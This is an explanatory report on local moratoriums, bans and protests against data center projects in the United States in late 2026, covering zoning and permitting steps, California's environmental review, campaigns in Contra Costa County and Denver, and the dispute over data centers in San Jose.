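# Local Moratoriums and Protests Against Data Centers in the United States, Late 2026

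## Data centers, local permits and the events of November and December 2026

In November and December 2026, town and city governments in several parts of the United States stopped accepting applications for new data centers or held hearings on whether to stop. Residents had pressed them to act, often over a particular project, such as a data center at a former coal plant in Bow, New Hampshire, or on an old golf course in Pittsburg, California. Most of these residents wanted a moratorium, a temporary local rule that stops applications or approvals for a kind of building while officials study it and write permanent rules.

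A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software, including AI models. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) apply the term to anything from an IT closet in an office building to a stand-alone hyperscale facility, which is a very large data center, usually for a major cloud or AI company. "Hyperscale" has no fixed size threshold, so towns that want to regulate only large data centers have to choose their own. In September, the city council of Mattoon, Illinois, set its threshold at 21,780 square feet, or half an acre. The City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that this is small compared with hyperscale projects, which can spread groups of buildings over hundreds of acres. The developers of the Imperial Data Center in rural Southern California plan nearly one million square feet, about 45 times Mattoon's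 threshold. It would be the largest data center in the state, according to CalMatters' *This million-square-foot data center would be the biggest in the state* (2026).

### What a large data center needs

Floor area is only a rough measure of a data center. Utilities and developers mostly use megawatts (MW), or millions of watts, to describe how much power a data center can draw at once. An American home uses a little over one kilowatt on average, so one megawatt of continuous use matches the use of roughly 800 homes. Maxwell reported in *East Bay Official Says She's Gotten Death Threats* (2026) that the Pittsburg project could grow from 99 MW to 500 MW. At full power, its use would rise from that of about 80,000 homes to that of about 400,000, though data centers seldom run at their full rating.

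AI has pushed these numbers up in two ways. First, a cabinet of ordinary servers draws perhaps 5 to 15 kilowatts, while one packed with recent AI chips can draw more than 100. Second, companies train large models by splitting one calculation across many thousands of chips. The chips must constantly exchange partial results, which works best when they are close together, so a company that might once have spread its computers over several cities has a reason to put them on one site. The increase is most obvious in places that have had only small data centers. The one developers want to build in Cromwell, Connecticut, would be at least 60 times as big as the largest now operating in the state, Pennello wrote in *Cromwell passes data center moratorium* (2026).

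A data center project first needs land, usually more than the building covers. The first phase in Pittsburg is a three-story building of 347,740 square feet on 22 acres of a 76-acre site, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Contra Costa Cities Race to Ban Data Centers* (2026). The rest of a large site leaves room for electrical equipment, distance from neighbors and later phases.

The next step is connecting to the grid. A large data center draws high-voltage power through its own substation, so the utility must first determine whether its lines and power plants can carry the load. If they can't, somebody must pay for new ones, which can take years to build. Land and electricity prices also affect where data centers are built. Klein, in *Bracing for the data center boom* (2026), called Massachusetts an unlikely place for hyperscale data centers because land there is expensive and commercial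 electricity costs 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with a national average of 15 cents. Neighboring Connecticut has offered the industry tax breaks. In a September planning document, the Town of Cornwall (2026) listed Connecticut's other attractions as strong electric infrastructure, fiber-optic lines, available land, and proximity to New York and Boston.

Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, so a data center also needs industrial-scale cooling. Evaporative cooling removes the heat by turning water into vapor, which uses up the water. Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid and releases the heat to the outside air, which saves water but often takes more electricity and more fans. Data centers also have backup generators, because operators promise their customers almost unbroken service. Batteries run the computers for the first moments of a power failure, and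 then the generators, which are mostly diesel, take over. Each generator typically supplies two or three megawatts, so a 99 MW data center with full backup would need dozens.

### Zoning, and who decides

Whether a data center gets built depends first on zoning, the local rules on what people may build where. A town's zoning code divides its land into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. For some uses, staff issue a permit to any owner whose plans meet the written standards, without a vote of elected officials. This is called administrative approval. Other uses are conditional, which means they require a public hearing and a case-by-case decision by a board, which usually attaches conditions such as limits on noise or hours. Many places use "special permit" or "special exception" for much the same thing.

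Data centers fit badly into zoning codes that predate them. Charlotte's code groups them with telephone switching systems under "telecommunications and data storage facilities." Groton, Connecticut, had the same problem in 2022, when its planning and zoning commission wanted a new rule to distinguish data centers from "telecommunication facilities," according to CT Examiner's *Groton to Consider Moratorium on Data Center Development* (2022). Cornwall's planners wrote that many Connecticut towns are only now realizing they have "little or no zoning language" on data centers. Officials usually give this gap as their reason for a pause, and the gap is real, though residents may hope a pause will do more than give towns time to fill it.

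The people who decide differ from place to place:

- Staff decide where the code already permits data centers and the plans meet its standards.
- A planning or zoning board usually decides on conditional uses. In Connecticut such a commission often writes the zoning rules too. In Wallingford the commission voted 4–1 to make data centers a permitted use in one district, after a hearing that stretched over three months, as Hartford Business Journal's *Wallingford OKs zoning change to allow data centers* described.
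- A city council or county board decides on rezonings and on most changes to the code. In New Haven a plan commission reviews a proposed moratorium and the Board of Alders, the city's legislature, adopts it or doesn't, according to Hartford Business Journal's *New Haven weighs 12-month moratorium on data center development*.
- Voters decide in many New England towns, at a town meeting, which may be an assembly or a ballot. In September the voters of Nottingham, New Hampshire, approved a yearlong pause by 1,335 to 143, a margin that appears in Connecticut Public's *Nottingham voters overwhelmingly approve moratorium on data centers* (2026).

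Some projects need approval from several of these bodies and from state agencies. Opponents can turn out in large numbers at a conditional use hearing. Administrative approval involves no vote they could influence, so their remaining political option is to get the rules changed, and a moratorium is often the quickest change available.

### Moratoriums, bans and refusals

A moratorium halts applications for new projects, so data centers already in operation keep running. The stated purpose of *Zoning Moratorium on Battery Energy Storage Systems and Data Centers* (Mullen, 2026), a draft for the town of Morris, Connecticut, is to "temporarily prohibit the acceptance and approval of applications." Projects further along may also be exempt. When Charlotte's council adopted a 150-day moratorium on June 8, developers who had already filed complete applications could still build. In Aurora, Colorado,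 Microsoft is going ahead with a data center despite the city's new moratorium (Harford, *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations*, 2026).

The moratoriums vary more in length than in wording. San Jose's pause was to last three weeks, Cromwell's is six months, Bow is considering one year, and Morris has chosen two. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, argues for at least 180 days in *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, saying residents need that long to learn about the issue and take part. This is an advocate's recommendation, not a legal minimum, but it helps explain why campaigners in San Jose were unhappy with a pause they had nominally won. Mattoon's moratorium renews each year until the council changes or ends it, so it could last indefinitely without anyone voting for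 a ban.

A ban prohibits data centers in every district and has no end date. A permanent restriction also has no end date, but it allows some data centers, such as those below a certain size or beyond a certain distance from homes. A denial applies to only one project. The board turns down the application but the rules stay the same, so another developer can apply the next day. A project can also end without any government decision. According to Harford, Vantage Data Centers gave up its proposed site in Aurora because of the concerns of people nearby.

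Groton took several of these steps in turn. Its town council first ended talks with the developer NE Edge over a site near Interstate 95, a decision that applied only to that company and property. Two weeks later, the planning and zoning commission set out to adopt a town-wide 12-month moratorium. Data Center Dynamics reported that after the moratorium, the commission voted unanimously to ban data centers larger than 12,500 square feet, which still allowed the small on-site facilities that Pfizer and other large local employers use.

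Data Center Dynamics called that rule a ban. It is strictly a permanent restriction, but for a hyperscale developer the effect is the same. Reporters also use "ban" for measures that expire, so counts based on headlines will be too high. For example, O'Connor, in *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* (2026), applied the word to every measure that voters in those towns approved on November 3 but described only North Berwick's as permanent.

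### The events in order

KQED's *‘In the Shadow of a Refinery’* describes moratoriums in three cities in Contra Costa County, an old refinery and steel district east of San Francisco. Oakley adopted the Bay Area's first in April, followed by Richmond in September and Pittsburg in October. Residents also formed a coalition to stop the Pittsburg project. In *San Jose Mayor Mahan defends data center expansion as community expresses concerns*, Gaines (2026) reports that hundreds of people came to a meeting at San Jose City Hall on October 15, many of them to call for a moratorium.

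On November 5, the city council of Northampton, Massachusetts, voted unanimously for a yearlong moratorium, a step that nearby Greenfield, Easthampton and Westfield had already taken (Cammalleri, *Northampton City Council unanimously approves yearlong moratorium on AI data centers*, 2026). On November 12, Amherst officials postponed choosing between a ban and a moratorium and agreed to resume discussions on January 6 (Merzbach, *Amherst officials delay decisions on data center ban or moratorium until 2027*, 2026). Sutton, in central Massachusetts, is weighing a pause after a proposal from the Kraft Group, the company of the family that owns the New England Patriots (CBS News, *Sutton, Massachusetts weighs data center pause after controversial Kraft Group proposal*).

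In San Jose, a coalition of opponents called People Over Data Centers held town halls across the city's council districts, including one each on November 15 and 16. By then, the city's three-week pause on approvals had begun or was about to begin. According to The Santa Clara's *San Jose Residents Say No to Datacenters* (2026), the pause ends on December 8, when the council is scheduled to vote on new standards. Also in November, Oakley's council gave first approval to a permanent ban on data centers in every zoning district. The ban takes effect 30 days after a second vote, which The San Francisco Focal expected before the end of the year.

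On Monday, November 23, the city council of Aurora, Colorado, adopted a pause that runs through September 2027, Harford reported in *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027* (2026). (Aurora, Illinois, is a different city, with its own pause from 2025.)

Two New England towns held hearings on Thursday, December 3. In Bow, residents met in the high school auditorium to argue over a one-year moratorium, according to Wisniewski's *NH residents voice mixed feelings on one-year data center moratorium in Bow* (2026). Officials there will refine their draft and hold another meeting in January, WZID reported in *Public hearing on Data Centers draws supporters from both sides* (2026). Cromwell's planning and zoning commission also held its hearing that day. News came on December 4 that the town had adopted a six-month moratorium after hundreds of residents turned out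 to protest a data center project, according to Moritz's *Cromwell enacts six month moratorium on data centers* (2026). On Saturday, December 5, dozens of people marched in San Jose to demand a longer moratorium than the one about to expire, according to The San Francisco Focal's *San Jose Residents March for Data Center Moratorium* (2026), which drew on a report by NBC Bay Area.

Some local governments paused data centers when no proposal was pending. Richmond had none when it acted, and in Connecticut the push for moratoriums and bans had outpaced actual proposals by late October (Moritz and Lockhart, *Across Connecticut, anxiety fuels data center backlash*, 2026). The table therefore includes both cities that faced a proposal and cities that acted in advance.

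| Place | Type of decision | Status, from reports through December 7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, Colorado | Moratorium | In force through September 2027 |
| Cromwell, Connecticut | Six-month moratorium | Adopted; reported December 4 |
| Bow, New Hampshire | One-year moratorium | Still a draft; next meeting in January |
| San Jose, California | Three-week pause, then permanent standards | Pause ends December 8; council vote due the same day |
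| Oakley, California | Permanent ban | First vote passed in November; second vote pending |
| Richmond, California | Moratorium | Adopted in September, then extended |
| Pittsburg, California | Moratorium | Adopted in October |
| Northampton, Massachusetts | One-year moratorium | Adopted November 5 |
| Amherst, Massachusetts | Ban or moratorium | No decision; talks resume January 6 |
| Sutton, Massachusetts | Moratorium | Under consideration |

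## How opposition groups form, and Contra Costa's refinery campaigners

Residents often learn about a data center only after officials have approved it. The city council of Pittsburg, California, approved the one on the old golf course 5–0 in November 2024, but large protests didn't begin until June 2026. According to Local News Matters, the city had met its legal duty by posting notices in places such as the library and City Hall. Amhari Perkins, a lifelong resident, found out about the project from a council member's Facebook post.

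The city called the project the Pittsburg Technology Park, which didn't help residents recognize it as a data center. Maxwell quotes Keesha Johnson, a homeowner who thought she knew what a technology park was until she saw the word "hyperscale" on the neighborhood network Nextdoor and looked it up. At a council meeting on June 15, residents asked the city to put a four-by-eight-foot sign on any site with a pending project, according to Contra Costa News' *Residents Blast Pittsburg City Council Over Data Center Approval* (2026).

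More people learned of the plans in June, but some had known for years. Mark Linde, 68, had followed the plans since 2018 and had complained at many meetings about the lack of public input. The president of the local chamber of commerce and the city treasurer warned the council in 2024 that opposition would come, according to the Contra Costa News editorial *Pittsburg’s Tone Deaf Response to Data Center Concerns* (2026).

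### Recruiting, records and hearings

Linde recruited neighbors through Nextdoor. Perkins started a Change.org petition that drew 13,000 signatures in a week, then formed a coalition called Stop Pittsburg Data Center. People anywhere can sign such a petition, so the total is a poor measure of local opposition. The petition is useful to an organizer for finding people who might come to a meeting.

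Campaigns move faster when a group already exists. In Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, a developer wanted to build a 250,000-square-foot data center 500 feet from homes. SGV Progressive Action, a local group founded in 2020, could call on its volunteers immediately, one of its organizers said in L.A. TACO's *How to Stop A Data Center in Your Backyard* (2026). Organizers held teach-ins, including one for about 200 people, and went door to door in December and January. More than a hundred residents filled the council's January meeting, according to Resilience, and the council passed a moratorium that night.

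Organizers also file open-records requests. Truthout's *Black Communities Across the US Refuse to Be Sacrifice Zones* lists them among the tactics of groups in North Carolina, Michigan and Arizona. The requests usually seek emails between officials and the developer, confidentiality agreements, and estimates of power and water use. Public applications often omit the name of the company that will use the building. In Tucson, Arizona, the local newsroom Arizona Luminaria revealed that the unnamed user of a proposal called Project Blue was Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Not One Drop*, organizers say this gave them new objections, about Amazon's treatment of unions and its work for immigration authorities.

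Anyone can read the California Energy Commission's file on the Pittsburg project without a records request. It lists 37 diesel generators of 3 MW each, which would supply up to 92 MW of backup power. Two Pittsburg council members sit on a committee that deals with data centers, but the public can't attend because the committee is only advisory and state transparency laws don't apply to it, according to KQED's *‘They’ve Been Very Quiet’*.

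Turnout at hearings gives a sense of a campaign's size, although counts can differ. Reports of the June 15 meeting in Pittsburg put attendance at more than 200, more than 300 and about 400. More than 100 people spoke over nearly three hours, for up to 90 seconds each. They spoke during general public comment, when the council isn't allowed to respond, and no council member asked for a moratorium that night.

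In College Station, Texas, 75 people spoke at a six-hour hearing and organizers brought more than 5,000 petition signatures. The city council then unanimously rejected a 600 MW data center. More people spoke in Pittsburg, but the council there had already made its decision 19 months earlier.

### Three cities in Contra Costa County

The opposition in Contra Costa County concerns three different situations. Pittsburg has an approved project, AVAIO Digital's Perseus data center, which would stand near a middle school and homes. AVAIO plans two further phases on the site. Pittsburg's council voted for a pause at a special meeting on October 26 (Quintana, 2026, *Pittsburg approves 45-day data center moratorium amidst heated pushback*). The 45-day pause covers only future phases, although residents had urged the council to halt Perseus itself (Hughes, 2026, *Pittsburg approves 45-day moratorium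 on data centers amid public backlash*).

A proposed industrial development in Oakley might have included data centers. In January, residents started a petition, *Halt data center development on Big Break Rd in Oakley, CA* (2026), asking for the project to be moved away from homes. It drew about 1,500 supporters, far fewer than Pittsburg's petition, but Oakley hadn't yet approved anything, and an elected official there took up the idea of a ban.

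Richmond had no data center proposal pending, although OpenAI had recently leased a 202,371-square-foot warehouse at the port, according to Grandview Independent's *On the Agenda*. City staff still recommended drafting a moratorium, citing energy, water, noise and the effects on neighborhoods that already live with industry. On September 15, the council voted for a 45-day pause, according to Khalid (2026) in *Richmond approves pause on developing new data centers*.

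### What the refinery fights supplied

Richmond's residents have lived beside a Chevron refinery for generations, and Pittsburg has had a steel mill and a power plant. Local groups have campaigned over the pollution for decades. Many describe their cause as environmental justice, the principle that people shouldn't bear more pollution because of their race or income, and that people affected by a decision should have a real say in it. The National Wildlife Federation's *The AI Data Center Boom Is an Environmental Justice Crisis* (2026) applies the second part of that principle to data centers, asking "who gets a meaningful say before decisions are made."

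The idea was familiar in Richmond long before data centers became a concern there. "We're here next to a refinery because of racism," an organizer named Saeteurn told Grist in an article about the Asian Pacific Environmental Network, which organizes people who live near the refinery. Richmond is 45.5 percent Latino and 16.4 percent Black.

The overlap between refinery campaigners and data center opponents is easiest to see in Richmond. Communities for a Better Environment (CBE), which has long campaigned against refinery pollution, organized the rally before the council's September vote, and the climate group 350 Bay Area promoted it. That group's sister organization, 350 Bay Area Action, had also joined a campaign against pipelines for captured carbon dioxide. The Chevron refinery was one of the planned sources of the gas, according to Grandview Independent's *On the Agenda*. According to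 Food & Water Watch's *Richmond City Council Votes to Pass Resolution Opposing Carbon Pipelines*, campaigners got a fact sheet into the council's agenda packet and brought residents to the meeting, and the council passed a resolution against the pipelines.

CBE used similar methods against data centers. On August 22 it held a family event to paint banners and print posters. CBE's announcement, *Richmond* (2026), said the aim was to ensure that "no plan to build a data center comes to Richmond." On September 15 the group served a community dinner at 5:00, held a rally at 5:30 and led people into the council meeting at 6:00. Its invitation, *No Data Centers in Richmond*, told supporters they could help just by filling a seat until the vote.

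Earlier campaigns had also shown that pressure on a large company could bring in money. Richmond dropped a proposed tax on Chevron's refinery in a $550 million deal with the company, according to a headline in KQED's *California’s Clean-Air Program for Polluted Communities Faces Crossroads*.

Campaigners also reuse their main argument against refineries, that regulators should judge a new source of exhaust together with the pollution people already breathe. Shiva Mishek of CBE told The San Francisco Focal that residents of the refinery corridor already suffer "terrible asthma outcomes," along with heart disease and low birth weights. A data center would emit far less than a refinery, so this argument depends heavily on the existing burden and on how often the diesel generators run.

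In Pittsburg, the older campaigns contributed more arguments than organizers. The coalition there grew out of a parent's petition, and the speakers in June included teachers and members of a progressive group, Indivisible Resisters Contra Costa. But Marifer Miranda, a coalition member, explained her concern by describing life between two refineries. *California's Latino Community Rejects Data Center* (Rodríguez, 2026) also describes residents worried about existing contamination.

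### Demands and replies

CBE called Richmond's moratorium "the first step towards a ban." The demands in Pittsburg were more varied. Perkins's petition asked the city to halt the project and use the land for things such as parks and small businesses. Other residents seemed resigned to the first building and asked for a two-year moratorium on the second and third phases. Some wanted a citizens' committee to oversee wildlife protection and a $750,000 payment from the developer. They also wanted later approvals to go before the planning commission and council in public instead of being handled administratively.

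That payment came from a lawsuit that the Center for Biological Diversity, a national conservation group, filed against Pittsburg in December 2024, arguing that the city had approved the project without properly studying its environmental effects. The parties settled a year later. The developer accepted conditions that included renewable electricity and recycled water, and the group agreed not to oppose the first phase. The opponent with the most legal leverage had therefore settled six months before most residents joined the opposition.

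Cities decide on these sites, so city officials gave most of the replies. Mayor Dionne Adams called residents' questions reasonable. Jordan Davis, the city's development director, said the city had gone "above and beyond" in telling people about the project, and that taxes from the project would help pay for roads and youth soccer fields. The city manager, Darin Gale, put the revenue at about $2.4 million a year. Officials also said the data center would use a quarter of the water the golf course had used.

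John DeLacio of AVAIO told the June meeting that the project would run on carbon-free electricity and wouldn't affect residents at all. The audience was so loud that the mayor called a recess. Tim Sbranti spoke for the county's construction unions, whose members want the work. He said the project had been under review for eight years and named about a dozen agencies that had examined it, from the fire department to the US Army Corps of Engineers.

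People complained that evening that nobody had checked the project and that they had never heard of it. Sbranti's list is a good answer to the first complaint but doesn't address the second. The city eventually conceded something on the second when Gale said it would now call the development the AVAIO Data Center Project.

Vice Mayor Angelica Lopez scolded the audience for rudeness and received an apparent death threat during the meeting. Council member Arlene Kobata later said that a woman had grabbed and shoved her at a public event, and that she too had received death threats. Kobata supports the project but was not on the council when it approved the data center. The mayor condemned the threats.

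### Elyria-Swansea in Denver

Residents of Elyria-Swansea, a mostly Latino neighborhood in north Denver, have built a similar campaign on older grievances. Three interstate highways surround the neighborhood, and The Colorado Sun also lists an oil refinery, a pet food plant and a gas-fired power station among the area's pollution hazards. CoreSite is building a large data center at 49th and Race Streets.

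The neighborhood coalition that organized against CoreSite's project also runs a land trust to develop affordable housing. Its organizers relied heavily on meeting people in person, and more than 450 people joined their neighborhood walks. Far more people signed Pittsburg's petition, but joining a walk takes more commitment than signing online, and it let participants see the site and its surroundings. The city's leaders later proposed a moratorium, though the project was already under way.

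A similar group, Philly Thrive, grew out of the effort to close an oil refinery in South Philadelphia and now campaigns to keep data centers out of the same area, according to PhillyCAM's *Resistance to AI Data Centers in Southwest Philly*.

### Who opposes data centers, and why

Polls are a better guide to public opinion than hearings and petitions, because people choose whether to attend a hearing or sign a petition. Heatmap Pro, a research service of the climate news site Heatmap, polled about 3,700 registered voters in August 2025. Some 44 percent said they would support a data center near their home, and about as many said they would oppose one.

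In January 2026, the Pew Research Center asked more than 8,000 American adults about the effects of data centers. About four in ten said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, and about as many said the same about household energy costs. Three in ten thought they were bad for the quality of life of people nearby. More people thought they were good for local jobs than bad. The survey covered the general public, many of whom have never had a data center proposed near them, so active campaigners' reasons may differ.

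Opposition also crosses party lines. Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks it, reported in 2025 that about 55 percent of the elected officials who had publicly opposed projects were Republicans. Truthout cites the same firm's estimate that developers have delayed or shelved about $64 billion in projects after local opposition, though some of those projects may have had other problems too.

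Most objections in Pittsburg were about the site or the process, such as noise, water, the nearby school and the late notice. A developer or a city could in principle meet them with a different location, stricter conditions or earlier hearings. Those changes are less likely to satisfy people who object to AI itself, because the data center would still run the same software. A few speakers in Pittsburg connected data centers with surveillance cameras, and Tucson's organizers objected to Amazon's work for immigration authorities. But Pauline Johnson of the Pittsburg coalition told KQED that the group isn't entirely against AI or data centers.

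These campaigns only partly fit the label "not in my backyard," or NIMBY, which critics often use to dismiss such campaigns. It describes people who accept something in general but want it built near somebody else. Oakley's petitioners asked for the project to move away from homes, and Keesha Johnson said that Pittsburg's did "not belong in a residential neighborhood." The label fits Richmond's campaigners less well, because they had no project nearby to move. It also doesn't explain the demands for public hearings and an oversight committee, which would be of little use to people who only wanted the building gone.

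A ban in one city can send a developer to the next. Environmental justice campaigners say this has been happening to them for decades. Sue Wilson, a Richmond council member, said wealthier cities could refuse such development while people assumed Richmond would take whatever it could get. Pauline Johnson made the same comparison with Walnut Creek and Danville, two richer towns nearby. Walnut Creek residents were among those who came to Pittsburg in June to speak against the data center.

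## How data centers are approved, and the dispute in San Jose

The approval that Pittsburg residents protested in June was already 19 months old, and much of the work behind it was older. A large data center can take years to get from a first conversation with city staff to a permit, and the public can speak at only a few points in that process.

### From filing to permit

A developer starts the formal process by filing an application with the planning department, including site plans and usually figures for power and backup generators. Staff check the zoning first. If the district doesn't allow data centers, the developer must ask the council to rezone the site, which gives elected officials an early chance to refuse. San Jose allows data centers in five districts, most of them industrial, and requires a special use permit in each, according to the City of San José's *Powering San José*.

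Environmental review comes next in states that require it. Many don't for a private project that needs only local permits.

Meanwhile, the developer negotiates a grid connection with the utility. Residents have no part in those talks, though they can comment when state regulators set the general terms. In July 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission approved an interim rule to speed up connections for very large customers of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the main utility in northern California. Until then, PG&E had handled such requests one by one, according to the commission's *CPUC Streamlines Electric Grid Connections for High-Energy Users* (2025).

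If the project needs a hearing, staff write a report that recommends approval or refusal and proposes conditions. Whoever decides then hears from the applicant and the public. The losing side can usually appeal to a higher body within a few weeks, and then go to court.

| Step | Who acts | What the public can do |
|---|---|---|
| Talks before filing | Developer and city staff | Nothing formal |
| Zoning check | Planning staff | Nothing, unless the site needs a rezoning |
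| Environmental review | City or state agency | Comment on the draft, mostly in writing |
| Utility agreement | Utility and developer | Nothing on the individual contract |
| Hearing and decision | An official, a commission or a council | Speak briefly, or send a letter |
| Appeal | A higher body, then a court | File before the deadline, often for a fee |

The hearing comes after the developer has paid for designs and studies. Local News Matters' *As San Jose eyes new data centers residents push back* (2026) describes opponents' fear that projects will have too much momentum by then for residents to change much. San Jose has also limited speakers at its council meetings on data centers to one minute each. Irene Manzo Jacobs, who lives about a mile from a group of data centers, complained in The Santa Clara's *San Jose Residents March Against Data Centers* (2026) that officials cut off elderly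 people "because they speak slowly."

### When staff decide alone

Administrative approval does not include a public hearing. In Gilroy, south of San Jose, the community development director approved a 438,000-square-foot Amazon data center without a review by the planning commission or city council, according to San Jose Inside. Construction began in 2025. In September 2026, the council temporarily banned new data centers while it worked on the process that had allowed Amazon's to be approved without public input, according to *Gilroy council approves temporary ban on new data centers* (Albanese, 2026). Elsewhere in the Bay Area, council members agreed that every future data center would need a vote of the full council after a large project bypassed them, according to Tri-City Voice.

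In Colorado Springs, Colorado, staff approved a data center known as Project Taurus on June 11, 2026, and residents then sought an appeal. Residents appealing a staff decision are in a weaker position than those opposing a conditional use. At a conditional use hearing, the developer has to persuade a board that the project suits the site. In an appeal, residents usually have to show that staff misapplied the written standards, and a large turnout doesn't help them show that.

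The case for administrative approval is that builders know the rules in advance, and a council can't reject a project because an election is near. Residents who want to influence projects under such a system have to do so earlier, when the city writes the standards.

In San Jose, special use permits currently go to the Planning Director's Hearing, a public hearing run by the planning department, according to the City of San José's *Data Center and other Large Energy-Use Projects*. Residents can speak there, but the officials who hear them are not elected. Several older applications are for conditional use permits, and the planning commission heard one of those in 2025. *San Jose Planning Commission recommends data center standards* (Chu, 2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, the commission unanimously recommended new data center standards, with a change that would shift authority over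 new projects toward the commissioners.

### California's environmental review and the Energy Commission

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires public agencies to study a project's significant environmental effects before approving it, and to adopt feasible measures to reduce them. The law applies to discretionary decisions, in which officials use their judgment, but exempts ministerial ones, in which they only check a plan against fixed standards. A California city that approved data centers by checklist could therefore remove the environmental review along with the hearing.

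For a large project, the agency in charge usually prepares an environmental impact report. It announces the study and asks what the report should cover, then takes comments on a published draft, normally for at least 45 days. The agency has to answer those comments in the final report. In San Jose, final reports go to the planning commission for certification, according to the City of San José's *Environmental Review Documents*. When an unelected body certifies a report, CEQA lets opponents appeal the certification to the elected council.

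Under CEQA, an agency can approve a project with serious environmental effects if it explains in writing why the benefits outweigh them. The law gives opponents information and grounds to sue, as in the lawsuit that led to the Pittsburg settlement, but it does not let them veto a project.

A data center's backup generators can make it subject to state approval. California requires a license from the California Energy Commission for any thermal power plant of 50 MW or more, and the commission counts all of a data center's generators as one plant, even though they serve only that building. The commission can exempt a plant of between 50 and 100 MW if it finds that the plant would not substantially harm the environment or energy resources. In these cases, the commission leads the environmental review. In its decision on the Great Oaks South data center in San Jose, it treated the generators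 and the data center as a single project. The exemption replaces only the state license, so the developer still needs a land use permit from the city and an air permit for the generators.

The commission applies these thresholds to the most power the building could use, since some of the generators are spares. A data center in Alviso, a neighborhood at San Jose's northern edge, has 224 gas generators of 0.45 MW each, or 100.8 MW in total. Its maximum load is 99 MW, according to the City of San José's *San Jose Data Center*. Great Oaks South, the first phase in Pittsburg, and a data center planned on Silver Creek Valley Road also have maximums of 99 MW, so developers seem to be designing to the limit.

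The Alviso project, which Microsoft is now building, shows that approval can take more than five years. The developer applied in November 2019, and an environmental report was certified in 2022. The city then asked for changes to roads and utilities, and the developer changed the buildings, so the city had to study the changes. The planning commission's hearing was set for March 2025. People could follow it on Zoom but had to attend in person to comment. The city lists April 9, 2025, as the approval date.

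### What San Jose and PG&E promised

San Jose began openly recruiting data centers in the summer of 2025. On July 25, it announced an agreement with PG&E that it said would make the city the West Coast's "premier data center hub" (City of San José, 2025). Data centers in the area had already requested nearly 2,000 MW from PG&E. The agreement set milestones and deadlines for delivering power, and PG&E is to supply 12 large projects by 2030. PG&E also pays for six city staff positions to coordinate those projects and speed up their approval and construction.

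Much of the extra capacity depends on two 1,000 MW transmission lines that another company, LS Power, plans to switch on in mid-2028. PG&E would have to build more equipment before customers could connect to either one. It has also proposed $1.5 billion of improvements in the South Bay, including new substations in North San Jose and Edenvale.

PG&E (2026) announced in January that the data center company Equinix was the first customer to receive power under the agreement. Equinix's campus on Great Oaks Boulevard gained 20 MW, for a total of 40 MW, which would bring the city about $2.5 million a year, according to GovTech's *Data Center First to Connect Under San Jose, PG&E Deal*. San Jose had earlier considered starting its own utility because it was frustrated with PG&E's reliability.

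Opponents call this fast-tracking. Erica Garaffo, who handles large power users for the city manager, denied it to Local News Matters: "Data center projects do not receive pre-approval or a fast-track for approval." She said they go through the same environmental review, outreach and hearings as other projects. Opponents haven't pointed to a rule that shortens any of those steps for data centers. But the city promises developers faster power connections and "concierge-style support" with zoning and permits, and the utility that will sell them electricity pays for some of the staff involved. This help may not change the outcome of any hearing, but it gives residents a reason to doubt that the city is neutral.

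### The projects

San Jose has about 20 operating data centers, and six more were under construction in August. The City of San José listed six applications under review in July, and The Santa Clara reported ten by December. The largest on the July list is on Orchard Parkway, where two four-story buildings would cover about 630,000 square feet. The California Energy Commission is preparing that project's environmental report, and its *San José Data Center 04 Notice of Preparation of an EIR* names a project manager whom residents can ask about taking part.

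Three of the six projects would put data centers next to new housing downtown. The developers plan 1,900 homes in all at those sites, and the future residents have no say yet because they haven't moved in.

Two other proposals in Alviso are as disputed as any on the list. The real estate company Prologis wants to build more than a million square feet of data centers on 159 acres that belong to the regional wastewater plant. The council agreed in November 2025 to negotiate only with Prologis. Five months later, Marcos Espinoza of the neighborhood group Alviso in Action said the city still hadn't contacted residents. Garaffo replied that there were "no official plans to give input on."

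The other proposal is a 250 MW Google development. The city classes it as a "large energy-use project" rather than a data center because it defines a data center as a facility whose main business is renting server space to other companies. Under that definition, a building full of a company's own servers might not count. Google denies that it is planning a data center. Masheika Allgood, a researcher on data centers and AI ethics, said in San José Spotlight's *San Jose wants to set standards for data center development* that the blueprints have all the characteristics of one. The city intends its new standards to cover both kinds of project, which would make the label less important.

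### Who objects, and what they want

The nonprofit Silicon Valley Youth Climate Action leads the main coalition, People Over Data Centers, whose members include Alviso in Action and the climate group Mothers Out Front. Conservation groups such as Green Foothills and the local Sierra Club have made similar demands, and Ellina Yin of the civic group Dreaming Collaborative gathered more than 800 signatures calling for greater openness. Speakers at an August listening session overwhelmingly opposed more data centers, with power, drought and pollution among their concerns, according to KTVU's *San Jose residents push back on new AI data centers*.

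Their most specific demand is for a cumulative study. Deborah York, who lives in Alviso, told The Santa Clara that she expects a total of 1.2 gigawatts there and that the city should "study that number, not all these projects separately." That total would be about 12 times the maximum load of Microsoft's project. CEQA already requires each project's environmental impact report to consider the project together with others that are likely nearby. But each report is prepared at a different time, so an early report can leave out projects that developers propose later. York wants one study before the city approves any more data centers.

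Some residents also want developers to disclose whether a data center is for AI. Deputy City Manager Manuel Pineda said in San José Spotlight's *Advocates worry San Jose will fast track data centers* that the city doesn't know unless the developer volunteers it. Angelina Cayabyab, a former employee of the regional air agency, argued that whether a data center is for AI affects its water use, its discharge and how often its generators run. The city could also regulate all three directly, without knowing whether the data center is for AI.

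### The city's reasons, and the three-week pause

San Jose officials expect each large data center to bring in $3.4 million to $6.8 million a year in utility and property taxes. They also see an opportunity to attract projects that neighboring Santa Clara turns away. Santa Clara has more than 50 data centers, but its officials said in 2025 that they had refused new ones because the grid was close to its limit. San Jose Mayor Matt Mahan argued that refusing data centers would push the jobs to "states with fewer environmental safeguards."

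In June, a council committee told staff to write uniform standards for data centers by December. Opponents asked for a moratorium in the meantime. Alice Kaufman of Green Foothills warned that developers would otherwise rush to file applications before the standards took effect. Officials replied that no new application could get through the approval process that quickly. Kaufman told San José Spotlight that if a pause wouldn't affect any project, it shouldn't be a hardship. Councilmember David Cohen said a moratorium would cause economic disruption for uncertain benefit.

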